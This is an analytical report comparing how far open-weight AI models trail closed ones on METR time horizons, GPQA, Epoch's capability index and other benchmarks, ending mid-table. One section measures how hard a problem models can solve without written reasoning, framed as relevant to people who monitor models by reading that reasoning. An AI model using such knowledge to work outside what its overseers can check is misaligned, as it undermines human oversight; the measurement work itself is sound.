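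Z.ai does not appear to have deliberately limited its model's cyber ability. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Chinese laboratories are tuning their open-weight models to be better at cyber tasks. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* quotes Z.ai's statement that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from later training. Z.ai calls the cyber ability "emergent", which would mean that it wasn't the main target, but the company also advertised the scores. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights because of the security risk and gave selected partners access first. The delay postpones the date from which a lag should be counted, but it doesn't make the model weaker.

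*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 tied at 60 points on Artificial Analysis's general index. But on ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored only 32% in the joint government test, while Z.ai reported 54% for GLM-5.3. Different testers produced the two scores, but a gap that large suggests that Moonshot put less into cyber training than Z.ai did, whether on purpose or not. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers another explanation, distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. If the stronger model refuses most cyber requests, its outputs contain few cyber examples to learn from.

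Refusals don't explain the low score. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the tasks, and GLM-5.2 never refused in CAISI's check of ten ExploitBench tasks. A developer could still limit a model's cyber ability by removing security material from its training data, but there is no direct evidence that Moonshot or DeepSeek has done so.

### Answers without written reasoning

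A June 2026 study measured time horizons for models that had to answer without using tools or first writing out any reasoning. This horizon matters to people who monitor AI models by reading their reasoning, because it indicates how hard a problem a model can solve without writing any reasoning for them to check.

The study put Kimi K2.5 at 1.1 minutes and the newer Kimi K2.6 at 0.5 minutes. According to the study, the drop may reflect elicitation that wasn't tailored to the model. K2.6 may also have become worse at answering immediately, for instance because Moonshot trained it to rely more on written reasoning. Trying several prompts on a separate set of practice questions would help distinguish these explanations.

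The drop would have a large effect on a date-matched lag. K2.6 came out later and scored lower, so the closed model it matches can't be newer than the one K2.5 matches. Its lag must therefore be longer than K2.5's by at least the time between the two releases, even if the prompt alone caused the drop. K2.6's score wouldn't affect a threshold lag at one minute, because K2.5 had already passed that threshold.

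The two Kimi horizons aren't enough to calculate a lag, which also requires closed models' horizons on the same test and those models' release dates. METR's list of closed-model records can't supply these horizons, because METR lets the models it tests act as agents.

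## Lags from question-answering benchmarks beside lags from time horizons

DeepSeek-R1 trailed closed models by 1.5 months on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, and by 3.0 months on METR's time horizons. For Qwen2-72B, the lags were 7.0 and 14.8 months. Both comparisons use the same release dates and date-matching rule, but they are thin evidence that lags are longer on METR's tasks. If o1-preview had answered about four more GPQA Diamond questions correctly, R1's lag would have been longer on that test than on METR's tasks. Most of the difference between the lags also disappears when GPQA Diamond is replaced with a broader index that has scores for all eight of METR's open-weight models.

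### GPQA Diamond and METR on equal terms

GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, and guessing would get 25% of them right. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, experts with doctorates get 65% right, and skilled people from other fields get 34% even with web access.

A fair comparison needs the same tester for all the models. Epoch AI ran GPQA on R1 to check developers' published scores and on Qwen2-72B to compare American and foreign models. Neither dataset includes the other six open-weight models on METR's chart. For DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b, results from other testers give a rougher estimate of the lag.

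| Open-weight model | GPQA score | Tester | First closed model at least as good | GPQA lag in months | METR lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | 38% | Epoch AI | GPT-4, November 2023 version | 7.0 | 14.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Level with the second Claude 3.5 Sonnet | METR | o1-mini or the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.4 or 6.2 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.7% | Epoch AI | o1 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
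| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | – | – | – | – | 5.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 80.1% | OpenAI | o3 and o4-mini | 3.6 or more | 5.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | – | – | – | – | 6.7 |

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025. The best closed score was 56% in June 2024, from the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and rose to 70% on September 12, when OpenAI released o1-preview. That was still 1.7 points below R1. The next closed model that could have matched R1 was o1, released on December 5. Epoch AI reported that o1 scored 20 points more than Phi-4, the best downloadable model at the time. Phi-4 must have beaten the 51% of Llama 3.1-405B, an older open-weight model from Meta, so o1 scored above 71% and very probably matched R1. The lag from December 5 to January 20 is 46 days, or 1.5 months.

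The match could easily be wrong. The standard errors are 3.2 points for R1 and 2.5 for o1-preview, so the standard error of the difference is about 4.1 points, more than twice the difference between their scores. If the two models are equal, R1's GPQA lag is 4.3 months, longer than its METR lag. The scores also come from different rounds of testing. Mistral Large 2 was tested in both rounds, and its score rose from 49% to 51.3%. A rise of that size would put o1-preview ahead of R1.

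The result for Qwen2-72B is a little more robust. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 33%, five points below Qwen2-72B, a difference that could also be due to chance. Treating the two scores as equal lengthens the GPQA lag to 11.8 months, which is still three months shorter than the METR lag.

METR's GPQA test put V3 level with the second Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 58% when Epoch AI tested it. OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview had already passed 60% six weeks before Anthropic released that version of Claude. If V3 beat the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 56%, the first closed model to match it was one of the OpenAI models, and its lag is 3.4 months. If it didn't, the lag is 6.2 months. The same two lags are possible on METR's time horizons, because V3 and the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet are almost tied there too. METR concluded that V3 was further behind on agent tasks than on science questions,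 but it compared V3 only with versions of Claude. The difference may disappear once OpenAI's models are included.

In OpenAI's own tests, gpt-oss-120b scored 80.1%, between o3-mini at 77.0% and o4-mini at 81.4%. OpenAI compared it only with its own earlier models, so another company's model may have reached 80.1% sooner, which would make the lag longer than 3.6 months. Scores from developers deserve some suspicion, but Epoch AI checked one model from each of eight developers and found no significant difference between the published GPQA scores and its own. For GPT-5, the published score was 85.7% and Epoch AI's was 84.5%.

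Epoch AI ran the science test for two of the pairs, and including the rougher pairs brings the total to four. If neither kind of test tended to give a longer lag, both of the cleaner pairs would still show a longer lag on METR's tasks one time in four. One of those two is also for a mid-2024 model that was already far behind, and the other, R1, is weak evidence on its own.

More GPQA scores for 2025 models would help, but the test is becoming less useful for comparing newer ones. GPT-6 Astra leads Artificial Analysis's ranking with 96.3%, and third-place Gemini 3.8 Flash has 95.3%. The difference is two questions, so chance can easily decide their order.

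Epoch AI also gives no credit for a correct answer in the wrong format, so a model can score worse than it would by guessing. Yi-1.5-34B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company 01.AI, scored 6%. For a model like that, a GPQA lag would reflect both how well it follows instructions and how much science it knows.

### Thresholds on GPQA

Threshold lags can draw on open-weight models that METR never tested. Epoch AI's two GPQA datasets give these:

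| GPQA score | First closed model | First open-weight model | Threshold lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | GPT-4, November 2023 version | DeepSeek-V2 | 6.0 |
| 50% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first version | Llama 3.1-405B | 1.1 |
| 60% | o1-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | 4.3 |
| 70% | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1 | 4.3 |

These lags look far shorter than those at low thresholds on METR's suite, which were 18.2 months at 5 minutes and 13.7 at 8 minutes, but METR's figures for 2024 are less reliable because some models are missing. METR has no score for Llama 3.1-405B, which was only about a month behind on GPQA. If it could have reached an 8-minute horizon, the METR lag at that threshold would be 8.5 months instead of 13.7.

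At higher levels, the lags from the two tests are closer. R1 was the first open-weight model in these data to pass 70% on GPQA and the first on METR's chart to pass a time horizon of 20 minutes. o1-preview had been the first closed model to pass each mark, 4.3 months earlier.

### The study of 17 benchmarks

*How far behind are open models?* (May 2026), by the team behind WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, drew on much more data. It found open-weight models trailed by about 4 to 6 months on nine public benchmarks and about 8 to 10 months on eight private ones, whose questions the public can't download. METR's time horizons are among the private ones.

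The team calculated threshold lags on each benchmark, usually at every five percentage points. It dated each lag by the open-weight model's release and drew smoothed curves through about 110 lags.

This method counts every gap that a new model closes, including old ones. One reader asked why the chart showed Kimi K2.5 ten months behind on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, when the model seemed closer to the frontier. The team answered that Kimi K2.5 had closed a gap of about ten months at a lower score.

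Few benchmarks have results for every important model, so the team rejected many thresholds. It checked whether each model recorded as the first to pass could plausibly have been first, and excluded the threshold if a major model was missing and would probably have changed the lag a lot. When the same two models were first to pass several thresholds on one benchmark, the team counted the pair once. It also excluded thresholds that no open-weight model had passed yet.

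The team was reluctant to combine scores from different testers. CAISI scored Claude Opus 4.6 at 63% on ARC-AGI-2, while the benchmark's organisers put it at about 69%. If a change of tester alone can shift a closed model's score by about six points, CAISI's 46% for DeepSeek V4-Pro shouldn't be compared directly with the organisers' scores.

Claude Opus 4.7 made most of these judgements and wrote nearly all the code. The team then reviewed the judgements by hand and overruled Claude several times, always to accept a lag it had rejected. The data, the code and Claude's written reasons are public, so anyone can repeat the judgements with a different judge. That would be worth doing, because whether a missing model "would probably" have been first is often a guess. With about 110 lags spread over 17 benchmarks and three years, a few guesses could shift the latest part of a curve.

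The team also acknowledges a statistical bias. The first model to pass a threshold has often had some luck, so a benchmark that tests more closed models than open-weight ones gives closed models more chances to pass early by luck, which lengthens the measured lag.

### What the METR, GPQA and MMLU results contribute

The study's headline numbers don't separate question answering from long tasks. Seven of the nine public benchmarks consist of questions: GPQA Diamond, MMLU, MMLU-Pro, Humanity's Last Exam and three sets of mathematics problems. The other two, Aider Polyglot and Terminal-Bench, test programming and command-line work. Most of the private benchmarks also consist of questions or puzzles, including two sets of FrontierMath problems, two sets of ARC-AGI puzzles, the reasoning questions of SimpleBench and a reading test based on long stories. The only private benchmarks that require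 working software are WeirdML and METR's suite, and only METR's suite measures the length of a task.

METR's results do not seem to explain why the private lag is so long. On TH1, the lags at the 20-, 30- and 40-minute thresholds are all shorter than the study's 8 to 10 months, and only the lag at 50 minutes reaches that range. METR's results also stop at Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, half a year before the date the headline range applies to, so they include no open-weight models from 2026. The study found the largest gap in its "reasoning" category, which contains three private benchmarks.

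The GPQA timeline has some of the study's best data, since Epoch AI ran all the models in the same way, 16 times each. R1's 4.3-month lag behind o1-preview appears there and on several other benchmarks. The MMLU timeline is much weaker because leading models now score close to the maximum on this older multiple-choice test, and because developers reported most of the scores themselves after showing their models different numbers of worked examples. The team kept it mainly to cover the early years, and it can't show how far behind open-weight models are now.

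Other scores in the study have problems too. The team had almost no results for Chinese open-weight models on Humanity's Last Exam, so it added five from public sources and developers' own reports. Whenever the study identifies the first open-weight model to reach a given score on that test, it relies on one of these five results. Among the private benchmarks, OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems, which could raise its models' scores. ARC-AGI's organisers send their private puzzles to the companies that serve the models. Closed developers receive the puzzles directly, but open-weight developers usually don't, because outside hosts run their models. If any developer has trained on these private problems, it is more likely to be a closed one, which would make the lag measured on private benchmarks too long.

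So the 8 to 10 months may be somewhat exaggerated. Still, the public and private curves have much the same shape, although they share no benchmarks. In both, the lag is smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and grows afterwards. METR's date-matched lags follow the same pattern, at 3.0 months for R1 and 5.0 to 6.7 months for the models that followed. The team repeated the analysis with only Chinese open-weight models and got nearly the same result from July 2024 onwards.

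### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) includes tests of software engineering, so it is not a question-answering benchmark either. Its advantage here is that it covers all eight open-weight models with a METR horizon. The next table applies the date-matching rule to the scores Epoch AI published in 2026, using METR's release dates. The score for Qwen2-72B, however, comes from the October 2025 edition, in which GPT-4 scored 126.

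| Open-weight model | ECI score | First closed model at least as high | ECI lag in months | METR lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | 125.5 | GPT-4 | 14.8 | 14.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 129.4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first version | 3.0 | 18.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 133.1 | o1-preview | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 139.9 | o1 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 137.2 | o1 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 142.2 | o1 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
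| gpt-oss-120b | 140.8 | o1 | 8.0 | 5.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 145.6 | o3 | 6.7 | 6.7 |

The ECI and METR's time horizons give the same lag for four of the eight models. The time-horizon lag is longer for three of the others and shorter for gpt-oss-120b. The average lag across all eight is 5.8 months on the ECI and 7.8 months in time horizons, but Qwen2.5-72B accounts for almost all of the difference. METR may have underestimated that model because its host was too unreliable to allow a larger token budget. For the six models from DeepSeek-V3 onwards, the average is 4.8 months on the ECI and 4.9 months in time horizons.

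The near-tie is partly luck. In the October 2025 edition, V3-0324 scored 136.2 and o1-mini 136.7, so o1-mini was the match and the lag was 6.3 months. In the newer edition, V3-0324 is half a point ahead of o1-mini, so o1-mini is no longer the match and the lag falls to 3.6 months. That change alone lowers the six-model average lag on the ECI by almost half a month. Even so, there is no sign in these data that open-weight models released since December 2024 trail further in time horizons than on a broad mixture of tests.

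The ECI includes programming tests that could be difficult in the same ways as METR's tasks, so it may hide a difference between question-answering lags and time-horizon lags. GPQA would give a cleaner contrast. The lag for gpt-oss-120b is 8.0 months on the ECI but could be as short as 3.6 months on GPQA.

### Epoch AI's three and four months

Epoch AI's estimates of the ECI lag are shorter than most of those in the table. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the lag had averaged 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The lag varied a lot within that period. Llama 3.1-405B matched the best closed model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the gap reopened when OpenAI released o1-mini. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months.

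Both estimates are short partly because Epoch AI counts near-ties in favour of open-weight models. DeepSeek-V2 scored 125 against GPT-4's 126, for example, and Epoch AI treated it as having caught up. For the 2026 estimate, Epoch AI used the following procedure:

1. For each day from January 1 to May 28, find the open-weight model with the highest score so far.
2. Recalculate all the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, keeping the open-weight and closed models' scores from each sample together.
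3. Count the open-weight model as having caught up with a past closed leader if it beats that leader in at least 5% of the samples.
4. Find the most recent date on which the open-weight model had caught up with the closed leader of the time, and count the days since then.
5. Average the results over all the days.

This is a paired bootstrap, which nobody seems to have published for METR's lags. But the 5% rule favors open-weight models. When Epoch AI instead required an open-weight model to have the higher estimated score, the average lag rose from four months to six.

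METR's lags would shrink under the generous rule too. If the errors in the horizons of R1-0528 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet have a correlation of 0.5, R1-0528 would beat Claude in about 6% of paired samples, which is enough to count as catching up. The only closed record it had not caught up with would be o3's, which was 42 days old when R1-0528 came out, so R1-0528's lag would be 1.4 months instead of 5.7. Comparing Epoch AI's four months with METR's 5.7 would therefore mostly mean comparing two rules for handling ties.

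Averaging over days, by contrast, gives a longer lag than measuring only at releases, because the lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model comes out. If a new one arrives every two months and is always four months behind at release, the daily average is five months.

Under the ordinary date-matching rule, the open-weight models that set ECI records in early 2026 trailed by more than four months at release. Kimi K2.5 trailed by 5.7 months, GLM-5.1 by 8.0 and Kimi K2.6 by 5.0. GLM-5.1 scored 0.06 points below GPT-5. If it had scored a tenth of a point higher, it would have been matched to GPT-5 Pro, and its lag would have been 6.0 months. None of the three models has a METR time horizon.

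Epoch AI changed its calculation between its three-month estimate in 2025 and its four-month estimate in 2026, so the rise does not show that open-weight models fell further behind. In 2025 it averaged the time between the closed and open-weight curves over a range of scores, while in 2026 it averaged over days. Four months is also well within the 2025 estimate's confidence interval. Epoch AI thinks its 2026 estimate may be too short, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and the best closed models aren't always public.

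### Artificial Analysis's indices

Raschka applied the same date-matching rule to another composite, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. The rule matched Kimi K3.1 Pro with Claude Fable 5.1, giving a lag of 64 days (2.1 months) when Moonshot released the weights and 93 days (3.1 months) on December 3. The lag at release was 95 days for Kimi K3 and 175 days for Amazon's Ergo.

Only one of the lags Raschka reports for individual models has a METR counterpart. R1 was 130 days (4.3 months) behind on the Progress Index, longer than its 3.0-month lag in METR's horizons. On GPQA and the ECI, its lag was shorter than METR's, at 1.5 months. o1-preview was released exactly 130 days before R1, so all these differences come from whether a test puts R1 just above or just below o1-preview.

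*How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) made a similar calculation in June with version 4.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The index includes the question-answering tests GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, as well as Terminal-Bench, a test for agents. Lambert (2026) describes the index as a composite of about ten tests and argues that reducing the gap to one number hides which abilities open-weight models have matched.

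The June analysis covers the 23 open-weight models that beat every earlier open-weight model. The shortest lag was 2.2 months, for DeepSeek V4-Pro, and the longest was 9.8 months, for DeepSeek-V3. GLM-5.2, the leading open-weight model at the time, was 3.4 months behind. In this analysis, the lag peaked around V3 and has since narrowed to between 2 and 3.5 months, but in the study of 17 benchmarks it has been growing since R1, which was released less than a month after V3.

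V3's lag of 9.8 months looks like an error caused by the Intelligence Index's scale. The index puts V3 no higher than Claude 3 Opus, from March 2024, but METR measured a horizon of 6.4 minutes for Claude 3 Opus and 18.5 minutes for V3. Claude 3 Opus also scored 48% on GPQA, ten points below the Claude model that V3 equalled, and was more than five points behind V3 on the ECI. The index uses tests hard enough for the models of 2026, so older models bunch together near the bottom, and their order there is noisy, according to the analysis. Without V3, the evidence for a steadily narrowing lag is much weaker.

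### Which lags can be compared

| Source | Kind of test | Period | Method | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, six models from DeepSeek-V3 to Kimi K2 Thinking | Agent tasks | December 2024 to November 2025 | Date matching at release | 3.0–6.7 |
| Epoch AI's ECI scores, same six models | Mixed | December 2024 to November 2025 | Date matching at release | 1.5–8.0 |
| Epoch AI's GPQA score for R1 | Questions | January 2025 | Date matching at release | 1.5 |
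| *How far behind are open models?*, public benchmarks | Mostly questions | May 2026 | Smoothed threshold lags | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private benchmarks | Mostly questions and puzzles, plus METR | May 2026 | Smoothed threshold lags | 8–10 |
| Epoch AI, ECI | Mixed | January 2023 to October 2025 | Average over scores, near-ties count as caught up | 3 |
| Epoch AI, ECI | Mixed | January to May 2026 | Average over days, near-ties count as caught up | 4 (6 under the strict rule) |
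| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | Mixed | Up to June 2026 | Date matching at release | 2.2–9.8 |
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mixed | November to December 2026 | Date matching | 2.1 at release, 3.1 on December 3 |

The first three rows use the same rule and release dates, so their lags are directly comparable for any model that appears in more than one of them. No other rows allow such a direct comparison between METR's tasks and another kind of test. R1's lag on METR's tasks is 1.5 months longer than its lag in the other two rows. For the six models together, the lag on METR's tasks is about the same as the lag on the ECI.

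The lags in the public and private rows of *How far behind are open models?* differ by about four months, but that is a difference between public and private tests. Reading the public row as the lag in question answering and the private row as the lag in long tasks would misinterpret both.

Most other pairs of rows differ in more than the test. Epoch AI's lags of three and four months come from different calculations, and neither uses METR's rule. Raschka's figure uses the same rule as the METR row but applies to a model that came out a year after Kimi K2 Thinking, so the shorter lag could reflect a change in the models, the test or both. The same is true of the lags measured on cybersecurity tests. METR could resolve part of this uncertainty by measuring Kimi K3.1 Pro's time horizon on a suite that also has scores for the closed models of 2026.

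## Why the two kinds of test can give different lags

The direct comparisons give only weak evidence that open-weight models trail further on METR's tasks than on question-answering tests, but there are good reasons to expect a difference. Developers may have trained on published questions, scores on older tests bunch together near the maximum, errors build up over a long task, and developers of closed models may have trained them more on long tasks. These explanations predict different patterns of lags, some of which can be checked against existing results.

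### Question-answering tests in minutes

Anyone can convert a question-answering score into minutes too. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025, did so for GPQA Diamond and for several sets of mathematics problems. For GPQA, METR used the average time that two experts had needed for each question. It also changed its equation to allow for lucky guesses:

> success probability = c + (1 − c) × sigmoid(β × (log h − log t))

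Here *c* is the chance of guessing correctly, which is 1/4 when a question has four options. The other symbols mean the same as in METR's usual equation.

The best models of the time had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on GPQA, mathematics contests, competitive programming and METR's tasks. A horizon of an hour or two therefore doesn't show that a test involves agents or long chains of actions.

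For some benchmarks, METR had only an overall score for each model, so it assumed a slope of 0.6 for every model and calculated the horizon that would produce its score. This conversion keeps the models in the same order, so it doesn't change a date-matched lag. If the lag on GPQA differs from the lag on METR's suite, the cause must be the tasks or how the models were trained and tested.

METR also found that horizons stop being a meaningful measure on GPQA as models approach the maximum score. GPT-4 Turbo did clearly worse on questions that take experts longer, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did almost as well on them as on quicker ones. When the time experts need no longer predicts failure, it can't be used to mark the limit of what a model can do.

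### Leaked questions and training for the test

Developers train models on huge amounts of internet text, which can include benchmark questions and their answers. They can also build practice tasks that closely mimic a public benchmark, which Cloutier and colleagues say is easy. Both raise the model's benchmark score more than its general ability.

This shortens the lag only if open-weight models benefit more than closed ones. If every model gains five points, their order stays the same, and so does a date-matched lag. *How far behind are open models?* suggests that open-weight models may benefit more, possibly because large closed developers have more varied data and more business customers, and care less about benchmark scores. If so, lags should be shorter on public tests than on private ones, whether or not the tests use agents.

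CAISI (2026) found a large difference of this kind for DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, the model was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. On CAISI's benchmarks, some of them private, it was about as good as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. CAISI had chosen its benchmarks before it saw the results. It also ran the model on its own cloud servers and reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA score, so poor hosting probably doesn't explain the longer lag.

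DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks may explain part of the difference. A developer that runs many tests and publishes the most flattering results will look closer to the frontier even if no test questions have leaked. Inflated scores are a less likely cause, since Epoch AI found that developers rarely overstate their GPQA results.

METR's test of DeepSeek-V3 on reworded and unpublished GPQA questions found no sign that the model had memorised answers. But this kind of test can't detect practice on similar problems, because a model that has practised on thousands of them will also do well on a reworded question.

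Agent benchmarks can leak too. The original fixes for the bugs in SWE-bench Verified are public, and OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that scores increasingly depended on how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. Leakage could make the lag on GPQA shorter than the lag on METR's suite, which is largely private, but it wouldn't make question-answering lags shorter than agent lags in general.

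### Scores near the maximum

Near the top of a test, models with quite different abilities get similar scores. Suppose a closed model's odds of answering a question correctly are always twice those of an open-weight model. Each model answers 198 questions, the number in GPQA Diamond, one time each, and chance affects every answer independently.

| Closed model's expected score | Open-weight model's expected score | Gap in points | Chance that the open-weight model does at least as well |
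|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33.3% | 16.7 | Under 0.1% |
| 80% | 66.7% | 13.3 | 0.1% |
| 95% | 90.5% | 4.5 | 5% |
| 98% | 96.1% | 1.9 | 16% |

The difference in ability is the same in every row, but in the last one the open-weight model would seem to have caught up about one time in six.

GLM-5.2 is a real example. In CAISI's tests, it scored 91.4% on GPQA Diamond and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%, a difference of one question. Anthropic had released Opus 4.8 less than three weeks before Z.ai released GLM-5.2. On PortBench, CAISI's private test in which agents rewrite programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%.

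Date matching avoids part of this problem because it uses the *first* closed model to reach the score. Opus 4.6, from February 2026, scored about 91% on GPQA in CAISI's tests. If that counts as equal to GLM-5.2's score, the lag is four months. If it doesn't, the next match among the public models whose scores CAISI lists is GPT-5.5, from April, and the lag is two months. The lag depends on a single question, but neither figure suggests that GLM-5.2 had caught up with the newest closed models.

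A nearly solved test can also make a date-matched lag too long. If faulty questions kept every model from scoring above GPT-5.5's 95.5%, an open-weight model that reached that score in April 2028 would have a lag of two years, even if it were as good as the best closed model of that month. Score ceilings therefore make date-matched lags unreliable in both directions, and consistently shorten them only under a rule that treats near-ties as catching up, such as the one Epoch AI used for its four-month average.

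Open-weight models can do well on public questions even when no model scores near the maximum. On FrontierScience, a public set of difficult science problems, CAISI measured 74% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 72% for Opus 4.6 and 79% for GPT-5.5. But wide gaps remain on other public tests. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in April that the top three open-weight models scored 34–36% on Humanity's Last Exam, and GPT-5.5 scored 44%. It also found wide gaps on the hardest agentic coding tests, so a test's difficulty may matter more than its format.

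### Errors over a long task

A long task gives an agent many chances to make a mistake. If a task has *n* steps, every step must succeed, and each succeeds with probability *p* regardless of the others, then

> chance of completing the task = pⁿ

| Steps | 99% success per step | 98% success per step | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 98.0% | 1.0 |
| 10 | 90.4% | 81.7% | 8.7 |
| 100 | 36.6% | 13.3% | 23.3 |
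| 500 | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.7 |

Two models that look almost equal on single steps can therefore have very different scores on a 100-step task. This is probably the most intuitive reason to expect a longer lag on long tasks, but it explains only the gap in scores.

Suppose the best closed model succeeds on 98% of steps in January and 99% in July, and an open-weight model reaches 98% in July. On single steps, the open-weight model is six months behind. On tasks of 100 steps, the best closed model scores 13% in January and the open-weight model scores 13% in July, so the lag is still six months. Raising the per-step success rate *p* to a power preserves the order of the scores, and date matching uses only that order.

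Trend-based lags don't grow either. A model that succeeds on 98% of steps has an even chance of completing a 34-step task, and one that succeeds on 99% has an even chance at 69 steps. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon, so a model with half the horizon has twice the error rate.

For compounding to lengthen the lag, open-weight models must be further behind on the steps of a long task than on exam questions. They could be if they are worse at recovering from mistakes. If an agent makes an error on 2% of steps but notices and repairs half of them, only 1% of steps cause lasting damage, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 13% to 37%. A multiple-choice test gives a model no outside feedback to help it correct a mistake. METR found that DeepSeek-R1 was bad at recovering from mistakes, so this is a plausible weakness of open-weight models, but it comes from their training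 rather than the arithmetic of long tasks.

If open-weight models were especially weak on longer tasks, their lags in METR's results should be shorter at the 80% horizon than at the 50% horizon, because an agent's 80% horizon depends on shorter tasks. Across METR's eight open-weight models, the average date-matched lag is 8.3 months at 80% and 7.8 months at 50%. This is only weak evidence, since METR reads both horizons off the same curve, but it doesn't support the idea that the lag grows with task length.

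The formula is also too simple for these agents. If every step had the same chance of success, the 50% horizon would be 3.1 times the 80% horizon for every model. METR's June 2025 data give a ratio of 4.5 for o3 and 8.3 for DeepSeek-R1-0528. Both models' success rates fall more slowly than the formula predicts as tasks get longer, perhaps because the models repair some of their errors or because some long tasks happen to suit them.

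Some tasks take longer without having more steps that can go wrong. In METR's cross-domain study, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If each extra minute had added another chance of failure, it would have answered almost none of the questions about the longer videos. METR suspects that the questions need about the same number of steps regardless of the video's length.

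In the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests, by contrast, open-weight models had longer lags on a simulated network than on short tasks. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi cites this as a sign that open-weight models trail further on longer tasks, though the institute couldn't rule out that GLM-5.2 simply lacked the skill for the next step.

### What developers train for

Open-weight models would have a longer lag on agent tasks if closed developers began training their models for these tasks earlier or trained them more. This explanation predicts a long lag on any skill, including agent tasks, that closed developers have just begun to teach, and a shorter lag once open-weight developers concentrate on that skill too.

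DeepSeek-R1 came out four months after o1-preview introduced reasoning models in September 2024, and narrowly beat it on GPQA and on METR's time horizons. But R1 did not catch up with closed reasoning models on WeirdML, which uses unusual programming problems. R1-0528 did better there but still fell short of o1, and Qwen3, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 then only roughly matched DeepSeek. Eleven months after o1-preview, open-weight models had not matched o1's advance on WeirdML. This suggested that the gap was not shrinking, though there was very little data.

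METR's results are similar. gpt-oss-120b was the first open-weight model on its chart to pass o1's horizon of 39 minutes, eight months after o1's release. Open-weight developers may have copied reasoning well enough for exam questions before they could make it work on unfamiliar programming problems. But WeirdML and METR's suite are both largely private, which could produce the same pattern.

Open-weight developers have since made long tasks a priority. Z.ai subtitled its announcement of GLM-5.2 "Built for Long-Horizon Tasks", and Moonshot advertised Kimi K3 for long-horizon coding. Moonshot published Kimi K3's results on 35 benchmarks, of which 20 tested coding or agents and only three tested reasoning and knowledge, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026).

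If training priorities affect the lag, it should have fallen on agent tests. Cloutier and colleagues measured how long open-weight models took to match the first closed models of each new kind. On tests from the reasoning period, which included competition mathematics and Humanity's Last Exam, R1-0528 matched o1-preview after 8.5 months. On newer agent tests, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months. They conclude that open-weight models take half as long to catch up with each new generation as with the one before, but this trend rests on only three periods, each with a different set of tests.

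The lag hasn't shrunk on every measure. Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, calculated lags on 18 measures from Artificial Analysis. The lag on the coding index fell from 15 months to one or two, but it grew moderately on most of the others, and the average stayed just under five months. The date in the title is when the lag on the overall index would reach zero if the trend continued, a forecast Dborin went on to question. Raschka found a lag of 93 days on that date, using another Artificial Analysis index.

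Dborin's results help explain why people disagree about whether open-weight models are catching up. A study that weights coding heavily can find that the lag is shrinking, while a broader one such as *How far behind are open models?* finds that it has grown since R1.

Kimi K3 shows the same contrast within a single model. By scaling01's calculation, it was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. On a preliminary version of Epoch AI's general index, it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. On FrontierMath, a largely private set of difficult mathematics problems, it still scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. If open-weight models always trailed most on long agent tasks, Kimi K3 should have been further behind on the Artificial Analysis index than on the other two tests.

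### Format or secrecy

GPQA and METR's suite differ in both format and secrecy, so comparing only these two can't show which difference affects the measured lag. Separating the two effects also requires public agent tests and private question-answering tests.

*How far behind are open models?* includes benchmarks of all four kinds: GPQA, the private question sets SimpleBench and FrontierMath, the public agent test Terminal-Bench, and METR's suite. The next table gives a lag for each kind. The public agent entry is based on four agent tests, including Terminal-Bench.

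| | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | GPQA Diamond: 4.3 months (DeepSeek-R1, January 2025) | FrontierMath: more than 7 months (Kimi K3, July 2026) |
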